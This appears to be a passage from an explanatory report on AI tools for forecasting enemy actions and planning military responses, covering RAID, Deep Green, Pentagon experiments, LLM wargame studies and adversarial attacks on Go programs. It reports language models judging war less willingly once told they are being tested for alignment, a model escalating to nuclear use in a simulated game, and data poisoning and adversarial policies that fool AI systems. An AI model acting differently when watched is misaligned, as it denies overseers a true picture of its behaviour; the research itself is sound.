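A third family of methods learns the enemy's behaviour from examples. The software trains on records of past situations, each paired with what the enemy did next, and adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit the records. It then estimates the probability of each possible next action in the present situation. This suits behaviour that recurs, such as which road a supply convoy takes or how soon shelling follows a drone flight, because a few months of war can supply thousands of cases. It is less suited to rare decisions, such as whether to invade, because the few examples come from different armies and decades.

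Simulated battles can make up for a shortage of real examples. In reinforcement learning, software plays both sides of a simulated battle, receives a score at the end, and gradually favours the moves that led to higher scores. The best-known precedents come from games. Google DeepMind's AlphaStar, built for the video game StarCraft II, first imitated recordings of human matches and then played against a league of other versions of itself, including some that specialised in exploiting its weaknesses. In 2019 it ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players. StarCraft hides most of the enemy's forces, so AlphaStar had to act on partial information, as a general does. RAND, a US research organisation, noted that such successes had raised the question of whether the US Air Force could use AI for planning and command.

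Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, is closer to the problem of reading intentions. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Software that had learned only by playing itself did badly with human partners, because it predicted that they would play as it did. Meta's researchers therefore trained a model of human play on recorded games and kept Cicero's search for good moves close to that model's predictions. This combined two forecasts that military staffs keep separate, the enemy's best move and its habitual one. Before each turn, Cicero predicted what every player would do from the board and from its conversations with them. Across 40 online games against people, it ranked in the top tenth of players with more than one game.

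Both games have fixed rules, an agreed score and a huge number of earlier matches to learn from, but the defender has none of these for the brigade. A simulator can provide millions of border battles, but software trained in it learns to beat the enemy its programmers wrote. If the programmers assumed that the brigade's engineers need six hours to bridge the river, and the engineers have learned to do it in two, more simulated battles will only reinforce the software's reliance on the wrong figure.

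### Language models in the enemy's role

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can play the enemy in a text-based war game. Analysts give it a written briefing on the two forces, the ground, recent events, and the role it is to play, such as the brigade's commander or the president who gives the orders. The model writes a move and the reasons for it. An umpire, either a person or another program, decides what happens and adds it to the briefing for the next turn. Analysts can run the same crisis a hundred times to produce a set of possible stories and count how often each course of action comes up.

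Text can describe things that are hard to put in a payoff table, such as a threatening speech or a quarrel between two generals. A language model may also generate a possibility that the staff left off its list, such as the brigade being only on exercise. Park and colleagues describe studies in which advanced models played opposing national leaders in a simulated crisis, and they expect language models to become important in military wargames.

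If the model attacks in the south in 60 runs out of 100, the tally measures how this model responds to this briefing. It is not a probability in the sense of the Bayesian example, and a different model or a reworded briefing may give 30. A thousand runs would make the 60 per cent more precise but no closer to the real commander's intentions. Only comparison with people's choices, or with what real commanders later did, can show whether the figure is useful.

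### How far ahead, and in how much detail

All of these methods predict the near future better than the distant future. A fighter on foot who covers 4 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 2 kilometres after half an hour and anywhere within 20 kilometres after five hours, so a tenfold increase in time makes the area to search a hundred times larger. Predicting further ahead also requires different evidence. A bridging truck's position ten minutes from now depends mostly on its speed and the road. Its position tomorrow depends on the commander's orders, and its position in six months depends on the politics of two countries.

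A forecast also becomes less likely to be right as it gets more detailed. If the southern attack, forecast at 62 per cent, would have a 50 per cent chance of beginning before dawn, and an attack before dawn would have a 30 per cent chance of using one particular crossing, the probability of the whole forecast is 0.62 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 9 per cent. A commander can move a reserve battalion knowing only that an attack is likely in the south, but a hunter-killer system needs the crossing and the hour to aim a weapon, so it has to rely on the forecasts most likely to be wrong.

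The number of possible futures also grows very quickly. If 20 small teams can each move in four directions, they have about a trillion possible joint moves (4 to the power of 20). Over half an hour, with a move every five minutes, there are about 10 to the power of 72 possible sequences, and doubling the time squares that number. Most of these sequences make no sense, such as those in which teams walk in circles, but software still needs a way to skip them. *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations* (Kott and Ownby, 2005) puts the search space of a small street battle above 10 to the power of 8,000, compared with about 10 to the power of 32 for chess.

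### RAID

That street battle was the test problem for RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2004 to 2008 under Alexander Kott. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes the aim as estimating the enemy's goals, deceptions, movements and positions during the fight. The friendly side had five Stryker armoured vehicles and 18 teams of four soldiers. The enemy had 20 teams of three insurgents, each team armed with rifles and a rocket launcher. They fought for about two hours in one square kilometre of a simulated city, over missions such as protecting four buildings or rescuing a downed aircrew.

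RAID combined several of the methods above. One component estimated each enemy team's emotions, desires and goals from its actions, using a Bayesian belief net, which chains together calculations like the one in the brigade example. A second algorithm simulated many copies of each team, called "ghosts", moving across the map. It kept the ghosts whose settings best reproduced the team's past movements and ran them forward in time.

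For detailed movements, RAID used a game-theoretic technique called Linguistic Geometry. The algorithm took one friendly unit and one goal, such as reaching a building, and constructed several sequences of actions leading to the goal. It then added the enemy's possible countermoves, the friendly responses to them, and so on, and grouped the sequences into clusters. After repeating this for every goal and unit, it searched for the best moves among the clusters, which were far fewer than the individual moves. Because each side's moves depended on the other's, the output included recommendations for the friendly commander as well as a forecast of the enemy's moves. A separate module looked for feints and hidden forces, partly by weighing what the enemy would lose by attempting a deception against what it would gain if the deception worked.

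#### The experiments against human staffs

In the first two experiments, both in 2005, a commander fought each battle twice, once with RAID and once with a staff of two operations experts and two intelligence experts. The two fights were several days apart, and their order varied. Five experienced wargamers played the insurgents as they liked. They were not told whether the commander was using RAID or the staff, and afterwards said they could not tell. A company commander would not normally have such a staff during a street fight, so the experimenters were holding RAID to a higher standard than current practice.

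The researchers scored each battle on progress towards the mission, enemy killed, friendly losses and harm to bystanders. In the nine valid pairs of the first experiment, RAID averaged 82.0 points and the staff 79.2. Without two of the battles, RAID's lead falls from 2.8 points to about half a point. In the second experiment the averages were 75.5 and 72.3, with a statistical significance of 81 per cent, well short of the customary 95. RAID won 11 of the 18 pairs overall, and a fair coin would give at least 11 heads in 18 tosses about 24 per cent of the time. The scores suggest that RAID was about as useful as the staff, but they are too few and too close to show that it was better.

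RAID's advantage was clearer in the forecasts themselves. When predicting enemy positions up to 30 minutes ahead, the staff were off by twice as much as RAID on average. In some games RAID placed 19 of the 20 enemy teams to within one building. It also identified demoralised teams 10 to 15 minutes before the staff did. In one battle it labelled an enemy team on the friendly flank "cowardly", the commander left the flank unreinforced, and the team never attacked. However, the insurgent players were acting out emotions assigned to them beforehand, which may be easier to recognise than real fear. Of nine feints, RAID detected four and the staff three.

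The conditions favoured RAID because both sides could see every unit on the map and the organisers paused the battle every 15 minutes for new forecasts. Commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so the battle scores measure its advice and its forecasts together. Kott (2008) adds in *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy’s) Mind* that this phase concentrated on the enemy's most dangerous actions and left the most likely ones for later.

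#### With most of the enemy hidden

In later experiments, the friendly side no longer had a full view of the enemy. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes wargames in which that side knew the positions of only 20 to 25 per cent of the enemy at the start and found the rest only when its soldiers saw them or came under fire from them. To measure accuracy, the researchers drew a circle around every estimated position and widened the circles until they contained half of the real positions. By this measure, 60 per cent of RAID's estimates were accurate to 76 metres or better, compared with 115 metres for the staff.

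| Measure | View of the enemy | RAID | Human staff |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Average battle score, first experiment | Complete | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| Average battle score, second experiment | Complete | 75.5 | 72.3 |
| Feints recognised, out of nine | Complete | 4 | 3 |
| Error that 60% of position estimates stayed within | 20–25% at the start | 76 m | 115 m |
| Position estimates accurate to 50 m | 20–25% at the start | 33.9% | 9.6% |

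The last two rows are the programme's strongest results, but they concern where hidden insurgents were at that moment, not where they would go. Kott and Milks concede that the measure counts only the better half of each estimate, and that a stricter cut-off could change the conclusion.

*Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) offers a reason for the software's advantage. Staff members often settled on a pattern they had already learned and discounted evidence against it, which led to gross errors when the insurgents changed tactics. Their picture of the enemy also tended to be less accurate the more they conferred. Kott and colleagues found that commanders with a more accurate picture got better results in battle, which gives some support to the programme's premise that prediction is useful.

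But human staffs may be a low standard. Joe Moore, a retired colonel who had commanded the mock enemy at the US Army's National Training Center, said that visiting units could rarely predict its positions or intentions. A machine could therefore match a human staff and still be wrong much of the time. Kott acknowledged that neither people nor computers could predict an intelligent enemy with anything near certainty.

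In August 2007 soldiers used RAID at Fort Dix in New Jersey, where a company commander consulted it from a command vehicle. Kott reports encouraging comments from the soldiers but no measurements of accuracy. Earlier that year, DARPA and the Army had experimentally integrated RAID with parts of the Army's main intelligence system for the first time, and Kott says further work on this was under way. DARPA aimed to forecast five hours ahead by the third phase, while in the experiments Kott describes, RAID forecast between ten minutes and two hours ahead.

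All of this took place after the shooting had begun, and the organisers had set each side's mission. The insurgents were there to attack the buildings, and RAID had to predict how they would do it. In the brigade's case, by contrast, the defender does not yet know whether there will be a battle.

### Deep Green and its successors

DARPA's next attempt, Deep Green, was meant for brigades. AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead* describes the design as it stood before work began. Officers would sketch several options for their own side and for the enemy on a screen, and a program called Blitzkrieg would work out how the combinations might unfold. Blitzkrieg was supposed to produce futures that differed in kind, whereas ordinary combat models simulate a battle hundreds of times and calculate the spread of casualties. When two forces met in Blitzkrieg, one might collapse, one might slip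 away, or both might fall back to regroup.

Another program, Crystal Ball, would compare these futures with reports from the real operation and raise or lower the probability of each. If a bad future became more likely, it would alert the commander in time to prepare another option. Unlike a single forecast, this approach requires only that the commander has already considered the future that occurs. The first goal was to analyse three options for each side in under 30 minutes, and the final goal was to do so in three minutes. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Beyond Chess* put the institute's share of the project at $5.9 million.

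*A Review of Intelligent Decision Support Systems for Land Tactical Planning* (Coombs, 2019), a survey for Australia's defence science agency, lists RAID, Deep Green and an earlier system called Weasel as the tools for generating enemy courses of action. All three were research prototypes. DARPA had meanwhile extended the idea to "grey-zone" activity, meaning hostile acts that stop short of open war. In I-Connect007's *Making Gray-Zone Activity More Black and White*, programme manager Fotis Barlos describes the aim as reducing ambiguity about adversaries and their objectives. This is closer to the problem of the defender facing the brigade than a street battle is.

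Language models and cheaper simulation have since revived the older ambitions. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project with Scale AI to bring AI agents and simulations into planning at major US headquarters. In 2026 Park and colleagues, who work for South Korea's defence ministry, its defence research agency and Inha University, proposed a system that would use AI throughout the staff method, from studying the ground to forecasting the enemy's courses of action. They note that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature any country's existing tools are.

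DARPA returned to the subject in May 2026, when it asked for proposals for a "tactics engine" that would combine live sensor data with detailed simulation and keep revising its suggestions as a battle changed. The copy of the request on FedOps lists game theory and theories of behaviour among the techniques DARPA wants. According to DARPA's *DISCORD* page, the programme is part of Ender's Foundry, a Pentagon effort to speed up AI-based simulation. The engine is meant to give commanders a range of very different strategies instead of a single best one, partly so that an enemy cannot accurately predict their choice.

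## How reliable the predictions are, and how an enemy can mislead them

In the Bayesian example, the software put the chance of a southern attack at 62 per cent and of a northern one at 17 per cent. An attack in the north would not necessarily mean the forecast was bad, because events with a 17 per cent chance happen about one time in six. Judging whether the software's probabilities are right requires a long record of forecasts and results.

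### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, an examiner gathers all the forecasts near 70 per cent and counts how many came true. Twenty forecasts can be too few for this check. A perfectly calibrated system and one whose 70 per cent forecasts come true only half the time are about equally likely to have exactly 12 out of 20 come true.

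Calibration is also not enough. If one military build-up in 50 ends in an attack, software that answers "2 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated but useless. A useful forecast must also differ from the base rate in the right direction. The Brier score reflects both qualities. It takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages the result over many forecasts. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.25. The 62 per cent forecast would score 0.14 if the southern attack came and 0.38 if it didn't. Software that always answers "2 per cent" would score just under 0.02, which looks excellent, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the base rate's score on the same questions.

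The other comparison is with human analysts who have the same information and deadline. Such comparisons exist for civilian forecasting. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists Brier scores from ForecastBench, a running test on future events: 0.096 for superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), about 0.121 for the general public, and 0.122 to 0.136 for the leading language models of 2024. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that searches the news, reconciles several forecasts of the same event and corrects the result for known biases. It equalled the superforecasters on ForecastBench.

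The correction matters because language models tend to be overconfident without it. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a test on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi in which most of the leading models did worse than the base rate. Developers can correct overconfidence when they have thousands of questions with known outcomes, as they do for elections and prices, but they have no comparable set for enemy brigades.

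The test events must also be later than the software's training data, which may otherwise contain the outcomes. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) therefore tested models on a conflict that began after their training had ended. The examiner should score decisions separately from probabilities. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four models forecast 104 football matches and bet on them at real odds. It measured whether the probabilities were right, whether the bets made money, and whether a model could identify its own errors, and found that doing well on one measure did not guarantee doing well on the others. A system could likewise produce a calibrated forecast of the brigade's plans and respond to it badly.

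### Too few wars to learn from

Calibrating forecasts of invasion requires dozens of comparable military build-ups, some ending in war and some not, but one border may see only three in a generation. Adding other countries' wars makes the sample larger but less relevant, since a tank army of 1973 and a drone-equipped brigade of 2026 prepare in different ways. Enemies also change their methods in response to what happened last time. *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (Davis, 2019) describes AI as a great advance in finding needles in haystacks of data, provided that one knows what one is looking for. Defenders lack that knowledge when an enemy starts a war in a way nobody has described before.

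Acting on a forecast can also change whether it comes true. Suppose the software is perfectly calibrated, but the defender moves the reserve battalion after every 70 per cent forecast of an attack, and this deters half of the attacks that were coming. Only 35 per cent of those forecasts then come true. The software looks badly overconfident, and the defender can't tell from the record which forecasts were false alarms and which attacks were deterred. The enemy brigade's commander may instead take the reserve's move for the start of an offensive and attack first. The forecast then counts as a success, although the response to it caused the attack.

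Medical trials solve this problem by withholding the drug from some patients at random, but no government will leave a border unguarded at random to get better data. Captured orders or opened archives may eventually show what the enemy intended, but usually years too late to correct the software.

Smaller predictions, such as RAID's forecasts of where a team would be in half an hour, are easier to score, but a good record on them is weak evidence that a system can predict a decision to invade.

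### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

The best-known public claim about military forecasting comes from US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland. Its Global Information Dominance Experiments tested software that pools data from many sensors and commands. According to The Watch (2021), the first two were held in December 2020 and March 2021. The third, in July 2021, involved all 11 US combatant commands in a scenario that began before a conflict with a major power.

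General Glen VanHerck, then head of the command, said the tools gave much earlier warning: "I'm talking not minutes and hours, I'm talking days." The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021) took this to mean that the Pentagon might someday predict the future with some reliability.

VanHerck's own example, in the transcript *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021), was more modest. Software learns the average number of cars in a car park at a place of interest. When the number changes, the software raises an alert, and a satellite takes a closer look. The software detects that something unusual is happening, but someone else has to work out what it means. VanHerck explained the extra days in the same way. Analysts might once have reached a satellite image late or not at all, and now software processes it within minutes.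 Machine learning had also begun to process all the raw data from a chain of northern warning radars, about 98 per cent of which had previously gone unanalysed. Faster processing of this kind can save days without forecasting the enemy's intentions.

Breaking Defense's *NORTHCOM Head To Press DoD Leaders For AI Tools* (2021) gives a more specific figure of three extra days' notice, but only as a hypothetical. General VanHerck asked readers to imagine that the United States had noticed Russia's build-up near Ukraine in March 2021 three days sooner. That build-up ended without an invasion, but a later one led to the invasion of February 2022. Three more days' notice would have helped diplomats in both cases, but they could not have known from it whether Russia would invade.

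There is not enough public evidence to test the claim. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) notes that much of the experiment is classified. It gives no number of alerts, no false-alarm rate, and no comparison with analysts working without the tools. The false-alarm rate would be the most useful of these, because even rare errors add up. If software watched 1,000 car parks and raised one false alarm at each per year, analysts would have to investigate nearly three a day. Air University's account of the experiment's stages covers planning around disrupted supply routes and a tool called Matchmaker, which generated options for deterrence and defence. Those stages tested whether commands could plan together, not whether warnings were right.

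A reporter asked VanHerck whether such warnings might become self-fulfilling. He replied that they would do the opposite, because leaders who know sooner can pick up the phone or reposition forces before they have to react, and that humans still made every decision. His answer is reasonable for a system that warns leaders, but it doesn't extend to one that acts on its predictions by attacking.

The series continued under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and reached its thirteenth round by spring 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reports progress towards two-way, real-time data flow between front-line units and higher headquarters. In April 2025, GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Pentagon still had no framework for measuring progress in the wider effort to connect its forces, and that few people knew the lessons of earlier experiments.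 Good forecasts require better data flow, and the published accounts of the series contain more evidence of better data flow than of forecasting.

### Language models and people in wargames

Wargames are a more open test of whether software can stand in for a human decision-maker. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models. The players advised the US president during a confrontation near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese crew members. China wanted to escalate in some games and to keep the status quo in others. Each model played 80 games per set-up, simulating the discussion of a six-person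 team.

The researchers compared how often experts and models chose each of 21 actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon handle targeting. But all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not more aggressive in every way.

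More important for forecasting, the models' choices did not change significantly when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. That is a problem for a defender who wants to know what a particular commander will do. The study also compared the models with experts playing the American side, so even a perfect match would not show that a model can predict Chinese leaders.

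Those models are now old. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer ones, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, with groups of graduate students in four training simulations. Three concerned tensions between states and one a wildfire in the United States. In each round, a group playing a country or organisation made one economic, one security and one political choice, each from three to six options. The models picked the same option as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second.

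Random picking would match between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, so by the second round the models were doing about as well as chance. Agreement fell partly because the wildfire, where it was highest, had only one round. But the models still agreed least with people in the contests between states, which are what a military forecaster would need them for. The students were also not experts, and their choices show what people do in a classroom.

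In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, with no human players. On every turn, each model predicted its opponent's next action before choosing its own. Actions were scored on a scale where nuclear signalling began at 125, tactical nuclear use began at 450, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. In games without a deadline, the predictions missed by an average of 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. All three averages were smaller than the 325-point gap between signalling and tactical use.

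GPT-5.2 behaved differently when it faced a deadline. In open-ended games, it was so restrained that it lost every one. With a deadline approaching, its typical peak on the scale rose from 175 to 900, and it won three-quarters of its games. In one of them, after 18 turns of mostly restrained play, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional effort. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign, which the game's random-accident rule then turned into full nuclear war. In another, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from the rest of the story. Even so, the forecasts were good while the opponent behaved as before and failed when it escalated, which is when they mattered most.

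The wording of the briefing also affects a model's judgments, so a simulated enemy validated under one wording has not been validated under another. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 current models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a war under 32 combinations of circumstances. The average was 20.7. When one added sentence told the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model's score fell. The chance of success had been the strongest influence on 17 of the 20 models, but with the added sentence, civilian casualties became the strongest for 12. The choice of model also matters. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

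None of these newer studies repeats the comparison with national security experts. Current models may be much better at playing a named commander than GPT-4o was, but these results don't show it.

### Decoys, poisoned data and randomised moves

An enemy who knows how the defender's software works can mislead it, a possibility the analysis so far has ignored. In the earlier example, the staff estimated a probability of only 0.1 that bridging equipment would move south if the brigade meant to attack in the north. An enemy commander who learns this can plan the northern attack and send the bridges south as a decoy. The true probability that the bridges move south before a northern attack then rises to, say, 0.5.

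| Course of action | Prior | Likelihood without decoy | Posterior | Likelihood with decoy | Posterior |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack in the north | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Attack in the south | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| Withdraw | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

With the new figure, the forecast reverses and a northern attack becomes the most likely course. Software that still uses 0.1 will give a southern attack a 62 per cent probability. If the defender then moves the reserve south, a northern attack's chance of success rises from 30 to 90 per cent, according to the earlier game table.

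A defender who suspects the trick and enters 0.5 avoids the mistake but learns almost nothing from the bridges. The odds of north against south were 5 to 3 before the drone detected the bridges and are about 4 to 3 afterwards. A decoy can therefore help the enemy even if nobody believes it, because it makes a good indicator almost useless.

An enemy can also act earlier, by poisoning the data the software learns from. The brigade might drive its bridges south before every exercise for two years, so that the software treats the movement as routine when it precedes a real operation. Egypt did something similar before the war of October 1973, when repeated exercises along the Suez Canal helped to persuade Israeli intelligence that the final preparations for war were another drill. An intruder could also alter the stored records directly. Poisoning is harder to notice than a decoy because the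 activity on the day matches what the software has learned to treat as normal.

An enemy that chooses its actions at random can limit how well they are predicted without planting false evidence. In the earlier game, the brigade did best by attacking in the north with a probability of 0.4 and in the south with 0.6. If its commander really decides by a weighted draw, the best possible forecast made before the draw is right 60 per cent of the time, and no amount of past data can improve it. The drawback is that the commander must prepare both attacks, and once the tanks start to move after the draw, their movements again give evidence of where the attack will come.

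### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

The cleanest experiment on how badly a strong program can lose to an opponent that studies it comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect the network's internal numbers.

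The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This adversary trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

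The adversary played poorly and lost to amateurs, but it could create one situation that KataGo misjudged. Human experts learned the trick and used it themselves. It also worked against other Go programs that the adversary had not trained against.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to the program's training games. The researchers put another version through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. Newly trained attackers beat all three. One pair of results in the table comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

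| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Examples of the attack in training, late 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same program, a different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program and attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| More examples added, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| The same program, the ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
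| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search often helped KataGo, and any fixed attack was easy to defend against. After training on examples of the original ring adversary's attack, KataGo never lost to it. But retraining the adversary, with 8 per cent of the computing used for the defence, brought its win rate back to 92 per cent through a slight variation on the same trick. By analogy, a forecasting system that passes a test against last year's deceptions may still be fooled by variations on them.

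War differs from Go in ways that make the software harder to mislead in some respects and easier in others. The Go attackers could practise against a copy of the victim as often as they liked. An enemy commander has no copy of the defender's software unless someone steals, leaks or sells one, and may get only a few attempts. Secrecy and frequent changes therefore give the software protection that a published Go program lacks. But a Go player sees every stone, while military software may miss some enemy forces and mistake decoys for real ones.

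### The human alternative

A supporter of these systems can reply that these weaknesses matter only if people predict better. Human staffs also fall for decoys, and in the RAID experiments they recognised one fewer feint than the software did. If a machine's forecasts are wrong 40 per cent of the time and a staff's are wrong 50 per cent of the time, rejecting the machine for its errors makes the defence worse.

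Another part of the reply is that deception is harder when the defender has many sensors. Suppose the defender watches four independent indicators, and each is six times as likely to point to the direction of the real attack as to the other one. The enemy plans to attack in the north and fakes one indicator, while the other three correctly point north. Starting from odds of 5 to 3, the odds of north against south become 5/3 × 1/6 × 6 × 6 × 6, or 60 to 1, so the decoy hardly affects the prediction. To fool the software, the enemy has to fake most of the indicators or hide the real preparations, which takes trucks, fuel and soldiers that the attack also needs.

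This argument is strong for short-range forecasts in a war already under way. Real tanks have to go somewhere, different sensors can check one another, and the machine's forecasts and the staff's can be compared against each day's results. It is weaker when the sensors share a flaw, for instance when they all feed one classifier that the enemy has learned to fool. It is also weaker when the enemy has enough to gain to justify an expensive deception. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England, using dummy landing craft, false radio traffic and reports from double agents. The deception reached all of the German command's several kinds of source, and strong German forces stayed near Calais for weeks after the landings.

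The reply is weak for the decision to start a war, because nobody has enough cases to show that the machine beats the staff. Even if the machine were better on average, its errors would be more likely to happen together. Ten headquarters running the same software may well make the same mistake on the same night, which is unlikely for ten staffs with different habits. An enemy who finds one trick that works, as the Go researchers did, can use it against all ten headquarters at once.

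## Turning a prediction into a decision to act

Even with a forecast that the brigade will probably attack in the south, the defender must still decide how to respond. A military staff does this by writing several plans for its own side, playing each against the enemy's expected moves, ranking the results, and giving every unit and weapon a task. Software can do parts of this work in minutes or seconds, but people have to decide what counts toward the score it uses to rank plans.

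### From a written order to a ranked list

Park and colleagues in South Korea have published a detailed design for these steps. In their system, a language model first reads the order from the higher headquarters and extracts the task, its purpose, and anything the order implies. An order to take a hill, for example, may imply securing the road to it. The software combines this information with a map of the enemy. Solid lines on the map mark units that sensors have observed. Dashed lines mark units whose positions a generative model has estimated from the enemy's doctrine and the terrain, so an officer who overlooks the dashes will mistake estimates for sightings.

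The software then generates plans. In the paper's example, a battalion has to capture a hill and a road against two companies and a platoon in front and most of another company behind them. Park and colleagues argue that current AI can produce every feasible plan here once it has the routes, the enemy's positions and the battalion's own equipment. A simulation tests each plan against the enemy's most likely course of action. The software then ranks the plans by chance of success, expected damage and the reliability of the estimate, and explains in which phase each plan gains or loses.

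Park and colleagues propose this design but did not test it, and they leave validating it in simulation to future work. They also want the final decision to stay with a human commander.

A system that tests its plans against only the most likely enemy plan can choose the wrong one. Suppose the forecast gives a southern attack a 50 per cent chance, a northern attack 40 per cent and withdrawal 10 per cent. Using the chances of success in the earlier table, a simulation of the southern attack alone puts the reserve battalion in the south. Across the whole forecast, however, the north is better, because the enemy's chance of a successful attack is 42 per cent with the reserve there (0.5 × 60 + 0.4 × 30) and 46 per cent with it in the south (0.5 × 20 + 0.4 × 90).

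Park and colleagues also suggest that one model could write both the defender's plans and the enemy's if it were given the enemy's doctrine to learn from. This would save work, but any blind spot in the model would then affect both sides of the simulated battle, so the simulation could not reveal it.

### Searching for the best positions

In *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025) at the Swedish Defence Research Agency ran a working program. They asked where a mechanised battalion should place its platoons to stop an enemy advancing across Rådmansö, near Norrtälje. The enemy had 16 platoons, three of them with tanks. The map had 14 areas, or "boxes", where a battle might take place. Sixteen defending platoons can occupy the boxes in 14^16 ways, or about two billion billion.

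The program uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with 256 placements spread across the possibilities and simulates each one. It then makes new placements from existing ones, choosing good ones more often than bad. To make each new placement, it either moves one platoon to another box, usually a nearby one, or mixes two placements by taking each platoon's position from one or the other. It simulates the new placement, adds it to the pool and drops the worst. With ten platoons, it reaches an answer after about 4,500 placements, which takes seven or eight minutes on twelve processor cores.

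When opposing platoons meet in a box, the program looks up their losses in tables from the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth. The losses depend on the two sides' relative strength, on who is attacking, and on how long the defenders have had to prepare. At the end it scores the placement:

score = enemy strength that breaks through + 0.2 × own losses − 0.1 × enemy losses.

A lower score is better. An enemy unit that breaks through adds 1.1 to the score, including the effect of its not counting as an enemy loss. Losing an equal unit of one's own adds 0.2, so the program will sacrifice up to 5.5 units of its own strength to stop one unit of the enemy's. A commander who needs the battalion again next week might want different weights, and the formula has no term for the people who live on Rådmansö.

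Seven platoons were enough to stop the sixteen. In the best placement, one platoon delayed the enemy early, five waited in another box for the main battle, and a tank platoon was in a third. The program also groups similar placements and shows the commander the best of each group, because an officer who sees only one plan can do little but accept or reject it. With seven platoons there were 51 groups, only two of which contained a winning placement.

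Seven platoons could beat sixteen partly because the enemy could not respond. Schubert and colleagues tested the program on a single scenario. The defenders could choose new positions after each battle they won, but the enemy platoons followed fixed routes recorded for a demonstration in 2003. The simulation also ignored terrain and weather, and nobody compared the program's placements with those of experienced officers. The test showed that a search of this kind is fast enough to use during a battle, but not whether its plans would work against an enemy who reacts.

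### Matching weapons to targets, and the DASH experiments

Once the commander has picked a plan, somebody has to decide which weapon to use against each target. Suppose the defender has an armed drone and an artillery battery, with the following chances of destroying each of two targets.

| | Bridging trucks | Command vehicle |
|---|---:|---:|
| Armed drone | 80% | 60% |
| Artillery battery | 70% | 20% |

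The best single match is the drone against the trucks, but it leaves the battery with a 20 per cent chance against the command vehicle, so the defender destroys one target on average (0.8 + 0.2). Swapping the two raises the average to 1.3 (0.6 + 0.7). This is easy to see with two weapons, but ten weapons and ten targets can be paired in 3.6 million ways. Flying times, fuel and ammunition complicate the problem further. US planners prepare each day's air missions on a 72-hour cycle. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that decision-support software would let them reconsider that decades-old timetable.

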